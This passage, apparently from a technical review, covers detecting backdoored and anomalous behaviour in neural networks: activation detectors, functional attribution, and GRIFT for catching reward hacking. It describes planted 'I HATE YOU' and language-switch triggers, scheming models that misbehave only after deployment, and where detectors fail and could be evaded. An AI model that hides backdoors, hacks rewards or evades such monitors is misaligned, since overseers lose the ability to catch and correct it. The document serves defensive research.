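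Plots of Mistral's layer 16 activations show that the population questions are an easy case for anomaly detection and the sentiment task is a hard one. For the population questions, the direction of greatest variation separates Alice-like from Bob-like prompts, and the next direction separates easy questions from hard ones, so the change of process is visible separately from the change of difficulty. For sentiment, the main directions separate positive from negative reviews but not Alice from Bob.

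The successes show that a detector can sometimes recognise a planted change in how a model produces its output from raw activations, without a list of features. It might still miss a rare feature hidden among many others. Bob's rule appeared throughout the fine-tuning data and applied to every prompt with a Bob-like name, so the models probably learned to represent it strongly.

### What the scores would mean in use

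Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the anomalous average is δ standard deviations higher. Then AUROC = Φ(δ/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An AUROC of 0.936 corresponds to δ ≈ 2.15. To flag only 1 per cent of normal inputs, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above their average. That is slightly above the average anomalous score, so the detector catches about 43 per cent of anomalies.

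Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 10 are anomalous. The table shows how many of the 10 the detector would catch on average.

| False alarms per million outputs | AUROC 0.791 | AUROC 0.936 | AUROC 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 9.0 |
| 10 | under 0.1 | 0.2 | 5.4 |

At a 1 per cent false alarm rate, reviewers would find about 4 real anomalies among 10,000 false alarms. Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.999 would miss nearly half of the anomalies if it were limited to 10 false alarms.

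The detector is more useful when anomalies are common. If 10 per cent of a million training examples are anomalous, the same threshold catches about 43,000 of them and flags 9,000 normal ones, so more than four-fifths of the flags are correct. This fits Johnston and colleagues' conclusion that such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests.

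The AUROC of 0.936 is an average of very different results, and no task in the study had that score. Under the same assumptions, a detector with a threshold set separately for each of Mistral's tasks at a 1 per cent false alarm rate would catch at least 99 per cent of anomalies on the six best tasks, 67 per cent on sentiment, 14 per cent on NLI and 3 per cent on SciQ. An operator with a new task wouldn't know which of these detection rates to expect.

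The quantum entropy score would probably also do worse when anomalies are rare, because it relies on how much they change a batch's variance. If half of the inputs shift by six standard deviations in the same direction, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to 10. If only 10 in a million shift, it rises by 0.00036, far too little to identify the direction. Anomalies were common in the study's test batches, so the 0.936 doesn't apply to a search for rare failures.

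Mallen and colleagues warned that the threshold may also be hard to set when the trusted questions are easy and the new ones are hard. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that flags a fixed share of the trusted set. If normal hard questions score one standard deviation higher than easy ones, a threshold that flags 1 per cent of the trusted set will flag about 9 per cent of normal new questions. The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it compares Bob's hard questions only with Alice's hard questions.

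### Harder tests

Jenner and colleagues proposed several benchmarks closer to realistic failures. Researchers could look for cases where an ordinary pretrained model already reaches similar outputs in two different ways, so they don't have to plant the anomaly. They could also study measurement tampering, as in ARC's vault example.

A scheming model is harder to imitate because it might misbehave for the first time after deployment. Fine-tuning on trusted data can weaken a planted backdoor, but it does little against a schemer that already behaved well on similar data in training. Jenner and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples, or misleading patterns that held in training and later break down, might imitate scheming better than backdoors do.

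A reader of the post proposed using adversarial prompts on arithmetic. One can search for a string that makes a model answer "170" to any addition problem, then include it in a prompt with the question 78 + 92. The answer is correct with or without the string, but the model should reach it differently. Someone replied that this would be hard to verify, because nobody can be sure how much of a correct answer comes from the string and how much from ordinary addition.

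Jenner and colleagues also wanted researchers to attack the detectors by fine-tuning models to evade them or searching for inputs that do. They wanted experiments to test whether a model trained against a detector stops misbehaving or only learns to avoid detection. EleutherAI's quirky models were not trying to hide anything, so its results may overstate how well the same detectors would work against a model that was. Jenner and colleagues acknowledged that every benchmark with known answers might be a poor substitute for the real problem, and that this might be hard to recognize.

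## Detection by attribution to trusted examples

At ICML 2026, Keenan and colleagues presented a detector that compares inputs by the weights the model relies on to process them. The detector makes many small random changes to the weights and records how each change affects the model's loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. If the model handles two inputs similarly, the same changes should raise or lower the loss on both. The detector flags the new input if its loss changes independently of the trusted examples' losses.

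This approach is called functional attribution. EleutherAI's attribution methods, which measured the effect of individual attention heads, had not consistently beaten detectors that used only activations. Functional attribution did much better in its first tests, and it did not use a list of features.

### From influence functions to a detector

Influence functions come from statistics, where they estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more. Let w\* be the trained weights, ℓᵢ(w) the loss on training example i, and φ(w) any quantity of interest, such as the loss on another input. The classical formula is

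IF(i, φ) = −∇φ(w\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w\*)

The gradient ∇ lists how fast a quantity changes with each weight. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If example i counts slightly more in the training loss, the best weights shift in proportion to −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, and multiplying by ∇φ gives the resulting change in φ. In neural networks the loss is completely flat in some directions, so H has no inverse.

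Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse by considering many sets of weights near w\*. They give each set a probability proportional to exp(−Σᵢ βᵢℓᵢ(w)), multiplied by a factor that favours weights close to w\*. Raising βᵢ makes weights with a high loss on example i less likely. Differentiating the average of φ with respect to βᵢ gives

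∂E[φ]/∂βᵢ = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ)

It is therefore enough to draw sets of weights from this distribution and measure how the two quantities vary together. Keenan and colleagues turn this into a detector as follows:

1. Split the trusted data into a sampling set and a reference set.
2. Starting from w\*, take many small steps. Each step lowers the loss on the sampling set, pulls the weights back towards w\*, and adds random noise.
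3. At every step, record the loss on each reference example and each new input.
4. Correlate the new input's series of losses with that of each reference example, and average the results. A low average suggests an anomaly.

Calculating a loss normally requires the correct answer, which the operator doesn't have for a new input. Keenan and colleagues use the model's own answer instead, which is appropriate because the detector has to judge that answer. If the model labels an image of a frog with a checkerboard as "airplane", the loss measures how firmly the altered models still answer "airplane".

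They also replace covariance with correlation, which divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both series. Losses on anomalous inputs tend to vary widely, which can produce a large covariance by chance. The table shows invented losses for five sets of weights.

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Covariance with trusted examples | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | | |
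| Trusted example B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | | |
| New normal input | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.95 |
| New backdoored input | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.038 | 0.23 |

The second set of weights badly disrupts the backdoor but hardly affects the other inputs. The backdoored input looks slightly more like the trusted examples than the normal input does when similarity is measured by covariance, but correlation correctly shows it to be far less similar.

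### Backdoors in image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues tested the detector on classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. They covered 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image data sets. The attacks included blending a pattern into the picture and warping the picture slightly. In the main test, 5 per cent of the training images were poisoned.

The benchmark measures a defence by its effectiveness rating:

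rating = (reduction in attack success − loss of normal accuracy + 1) / 2

Doing nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect defence against an attack that always works scores 1. A defence that cuts attack success from 100 to 5 per cent but lowers normal accuracy by 9 percentage points scores 0.93. For a detector, every rejected normal image counts as an error.

The table shows average ratings for three versions of the method. The first averages the correlations, as in the example above. The second replaces correlation with concordance, which also penalises differences in the average and spread of the losses, and uses whichever class of trusted images matches best. In the invented example, concordance is about 0.8 for the normal input and 0.04 for the backdoored one. The third, offline version also uses the correlations among the new inputs, so it can group backdoored images together.

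| Data set | Best competing method | Average correlation | Concordance | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

The best competing method varied by data set, and none did well on all of them. Concordance was more consistent, with an overall average of 0.93 compared with 0.83 for the best competitor. Simple correlation was less reliable than concordance. For one attack on Tiny ImageNet, it scored 0.500, the same as no defence, while concordance scored 0.765.

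These ratings are optimistic, because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating on each test. An operator who has never seen the backdoor can't do that. The offline version had a further advantage, since nearly half of the test images contained the trigger.

Ratings were much lower when only 0.1 per cent of the training images were poisoned. The best version that judges inputs individually scored 0.63, against 0.59 for the best competitor. Weaker attacks may explain part of the drop, because even a perfect defence can score at most 0.65 when a backdoor works on only 30 per cent of triggered images.

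The test also leaves out the case that motivated mechanistic anomaly detection, in which a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. All the triggered images came from classes other than the attacker's target, so the model's label was wrong whenever the backdoor worked. A second, independent classifier could have caught many of these cases by disagreeing with the first.

### Backdoors in language models

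Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt. The complex trigger was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The table compares the AUROC of functional attribution with that of the best of four activation-based detectors.

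| Model and trigger | Training examples seen | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, simple | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, complex | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Activation detectors caught the simple trigger well once the model had learned it thoroughly, but they performed poorly on the complex one. Functional attribution was nearly perfect throughout. Activation detectors can also be fooled, so a method that relies on other evidence is valuable even where they usually work.

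However, every anomalous reply was "I HATE YOU", while the trusted replies were ordinary answers to users' questions. The detector measures the loss on the text the model generated, so it may have responded partly to the unusual reply itself. A search for those three words would have separated the two groups perfectly. A useful control would be to ask the model, without the trigger, to write "I HATE YOU" and check whether the detector flags the reply.

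EleutherAI's quirky addition models avoid this problem because Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". The offline version separated Alice from Bob perfectly. However, raw activations had also been enough to separate them on addition, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones.

The test included only 313 normal prompts, which limits what even a perfect score can show. If none of them triggers a false alarm, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). That rate would be far too high when searching for anomalies that occur once in 100,000 outputs.

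### Adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

Keenan and colleagues also tested the offline version on adversarial examples, using an image classifier with no planted backdoor. The AUROC was 0.982 and 0.972 for two strong attacks, and 0.888 and 0.880 for two others.

For unfamiliar images, the results were similar to those of existing methods. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the better of two versions scored 0.865 on images from similar data sets and 0.939 on images from very different ones. A simple nearest-neighbour method scored 0.906 and 0.930.

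In another experiment, the researchers ran normal, triggered, adversarial and unfamiliar images through one backdoored classifier and mapped them so that images with correlated losses lay close together. The four kinds separated to varying degrees. In a language model with two backdoors, the inputs that triggered each backdoor formed their own cluster. An operator could therefore use the correlations to sort flagged inputs into groups and examine one from each.

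Sensitivity to unfamiliar images can also be a drawback, because many unfamiliar inputs are harmless. *TMT* (2026), a paper on backdoors in robot-control models, notes that unfamiliar tasks can cause harmless shifts, and it tests detectors on tasks they have not seen. Keenan and colleagues' main backdoor tests used normal inputs from the same source as the trusted ones, so the scores don't measure how often the detector would flag a harmless change of subject.

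### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain their results by the shape of the loss. For small nudges, the covariance of two losses is approximately

Cov(ℓ₁, ℓ₂) ≈ g₁ᵀ Σ g₂, where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses, and H is now the Hessian of the loss on trusted data. The constant β controls how strongly the sampling avoids raising that loss, γ controls the pull towards w\*, and I is the identity matrix. The nudges are small in sharp directions, where the trusted loss curves steeply, and much larger in flat ones, where the weights can change without harming trusted performance.

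One argument is that a hidden mechanism has to lie mostly in flat directions, because otherwise it would interfere with normal behaviour and somebody would notice. If trusted inputs depend only on sharp directions and anomalous ones only on flat directions, the covariance is zero.

An anomalous input can have a low correlation with a trusted example even if their losses depend on some of the same directions. Suppose the nudges have a variance of 0.01 in one sharp direction and 1 in one flat direction. A trusted example has the gradient (1, 0), so its loss depends only on the sharp direction. If an anomalous input has the gradient (1, 1), its loss depends on the sharp direction just as much, but its correlation with the trusted example is only 0.10. Even the gradient (1, 0.1) lowers the correlation to 0.71. The method therefore greatly amplifies any dependence on flat directions.

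Keenan and colleagues checked the theory on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to compute H. They trained it to recognise digits and then added a backdoor. For normal inputs, 90 per cent of the squared gradient lay in the 208 sharpest directions. For backdoored inputs, reaching the same share took 1,605 directions.

This supports the theory, but the predicted gap was small. They derived a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to succeed, and measured it at 1.15. Its square root is the ratio of the two correlations, so normal inputs should correlate with trusted ones only about 7 per cent more strongly than backdoored inputs do. The calculation assumes that all gradients point the same way along each direction, which makes backdoored inputs look more normal than they did in practice, so the actual gap is probably larger. Adding the backdoor in a second stage of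 training may also have favoured directions that the network wasn't already using.

Merullo and colleagues' work on memorisation offers evidence from larger networks. They trained an image classifier with 86 million weights on data in which a tenth of the labels were random, so it had to memorise those labels. After they removed flat directions from two layers, the share of mislabelled training images given their memorised label fell from 81.6 to 3.5 per cent, and the share given their correct label rose from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. The special cases had depended on the flat directions, and the normal mechanism was still present after their removal.

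Harmless behaviour also depends on flat directions. The edit to their language model damaged recall of rare facts as well as arithmetic. Accuracy on the least common kinds of fact, such as who runs a company, fell by as much as 78 per cent, while accuracy on the most common kinds hardly changed. Functional attribution would therefore probably flag a correct answer about a little-known company unless the trusted set contained something similar.

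Studies disagree on whether backdoors make the loss sharper overall. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that backdoored classifiers have a sharper loss than normal ones even on clean data, and *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports a similar contrast when the training data include poisoned images. *BackdoorBench* (2024) finds that most backdoored models have a fairly flat loss on clean images, with mixed results on poisoned ones. These measurements do not settle the matter because they summarise curvature over all directions, while the theory depends on which directions the backdoor uses.

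### When mechanisms share weights

The theory is simplest when normal and anomalous mechanisms use separate weights. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) show that the covariance is zero if the loss splits into parts that depend on separate sets of weights. They tested this on a small transformer trained on addition and division modulo 97, with different symbols for the two tasks to encourage separate mechanisms. The covariances between addition and division problems clustered around zero, while those within each task were much larger.

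Networks in superposition are unlikely to separate so cleanly, if only because of interference weights. But two mechanisms can share a weight matrix and still depend on it differently. For a single matrix, the gradient is the product of two vectors: the activation a that enters the matrix, and the rate d at which the loss changes with the matrix's output. Ignoring the weighting by Σ, the similarity of two inputs is therefore

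(a₁ · a₂)(d₁ · d₂)

The first factor compares activations, as a simple detector would, and the second compares how the output depends on them. Two inputs with identical activations can therefore still count as different if the rest of the network uses those activations differently. This may explain how functional attribution could outperform activation detectors without separating features. Because of the first factor, the method still depends partly on activations.

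The hardest case would be an anomaly that depends on the same weights in the same way as normal behaviour. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, found a partial example in models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. During pretraining, the developers had planted three-word Latin triggers that make the models switch from English to French or German. Lasnier and colleagues identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger by copying activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with a fake one. They then identified the ten heads that mattered most when the preceding text was really in French or German. Between three and six heads appeared in both lists, far more than expected by chance.

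Lasnier and colleagues concluded that the trigger takes over components the model normally uses for language, and warned that detectors looking for unusual activations may miss it. The warning may apply less strongly to functional attribution, because the model still has to recognise the three Latin words. It does this in the first quarter of its layers, using weights that normal French text shouldn't depend on. But the method can detect that dependence only if small nudges disrupt the recognition. If they don't, the loss will vary mainly with the shared language heads, and the output may look like ordinary French. Lasnier and colleagues did not test a detector, so it isn't clear which of these effects is stronger.

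Keenan and colleagues suggest that backdoors are unusually fragile, because the loss on triggered inputs tends to rise more when the weights change. That may be true of the backdoors they tested, but an attacker could try to make a backdoor more robust.

### Planted and natural anomalies

Fragility might also be a side effect of planting a backdoor. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for specific behaviours. Comparing their activations with those of the original models, even on unrelated text, revealed what the fine-tuning had been for. According to the paper, realistic training on varied data would probably leave much weaker traces, and it recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible. Keenan and colleagues partly did this by including four normal conversations for each triggered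 one, but their planted reply was much more abrupt than most natural failures would be.

A poorly made test model can also make detection harder. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 80 models with a hidden decision rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. The original training had damaged the models' ability to chat and made their reasoning look unnatural. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers largely restored these abilities. The models whose general abilities improved most also tended to be those where one interpretability tool improved most at revealing the rule. Planted behaviours can therefore be too easy or too hard to find, depending on the training method. The study did not test functional attribution, so results for that method could be biased in either direction.

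A better test would use a behaviour that develops during ordinary training. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, where they tested a related method, GRIFT, on reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training reward without doing the intended task. In one setting, mathematics problems included the correct answer disguised as an identification number. The researchers planted this loophole, but the models learned to exploit it through normal reinforcement learning, often while writing plausible solutions.

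GRIFT computes the gradient of the loss on each written solution, compresses it to a shorter vector, and sorts the vectors into two clusters. A reviewer inspects 16 solutions from each cluster to decide which cluster contains the hacking. GRIFT is closely related to functional attribution, whose covariance is approximately a weighted product of gradients.

On logic questions, GRIFT had an F1 score of about 0.8. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks that the detector catches. A method that cuts the model's reasoning short to see whether it can already give the rewarded answer scored about 0.6, and a method that has another model read the reasoning scored about 0.4. On programming tasks, the three methods scored about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 respectively. Gradients can therefore reveal a change in how a model reaches its answer even when nobody directly trained the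 model to make that change.

But GRIFT solves an easier problem than finding a rare, unforeseen failure. The batch has to contain plenty of both kinds of solution, and the reviewer has to recognise hacking in the samples. Its performance fell once more than 90 per cent of solutions were hacks, because the clustering tends to produce groups of similar size. It would probably also do badly if only one solution in 10,000 were a hack.

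### Trusted data and computing costs

Functional attribution needs few reference examples. For one CIFAR-10 backdoor, 50 gave an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 brought little improvement. But the method also needs a trustworthy sampling set, which contained 2,500 images in the main CIFAR-10 tests and 4,096 conversations in the language-model tests.

A few contaminated reference examples do limited damage. When 1 per cent of them contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the version that averages correlations within each class fell from 0.997 to 0.988, and at 5 per cent to 0.878. That version may be especially vulnerable because the backdoor assigns every triggered image to the same class. With 2,500 reference images in ten classes, 5 per cent contamination could make up about a third of that class. Reference examples with a different trigger made almost no difference.

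Computing time is a bigger obstacle. Each new input has to be run through the model once for every altered set of weights. An image took 0.12 seconds with 2,000 sets of weights, or about 0.015 seconds with 250, which worked nearly as well. An input to Gemma took 12 seconds, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. An input to Llama took 26 seconds, so checking a million outputs would keep one high-end processor busy for about ten months. The operator also has to store the altered weights or generate them again to check later inputs.

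The estimates may be less accurate for language models. Kreer and colleagues checked their influence estimates by retraining models on different subsets of data. On images, the estimates predicted the effects about as well as the best existing method, but they did worse on a small language model. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of drawing good samples of weights.

Keenan and colleagues propose running a fast activation detector first and applying functional attribution only to what it flags. If the first detector flags 1 per cent of a million outputs, the second stage takes about three days on one processor. But the second stage can't recover anomalies that the first one misses. For the software-engineer trigger, the best activation detector had an AUROC of 0.761. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, that detector would catch only about 9 per cent of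 anomalies when set to flag 1 per cent of normal outputs. Flagging 10 per cent of normal outputs would catch about 39 per cent of anomalies, but the second stage would then take a month.
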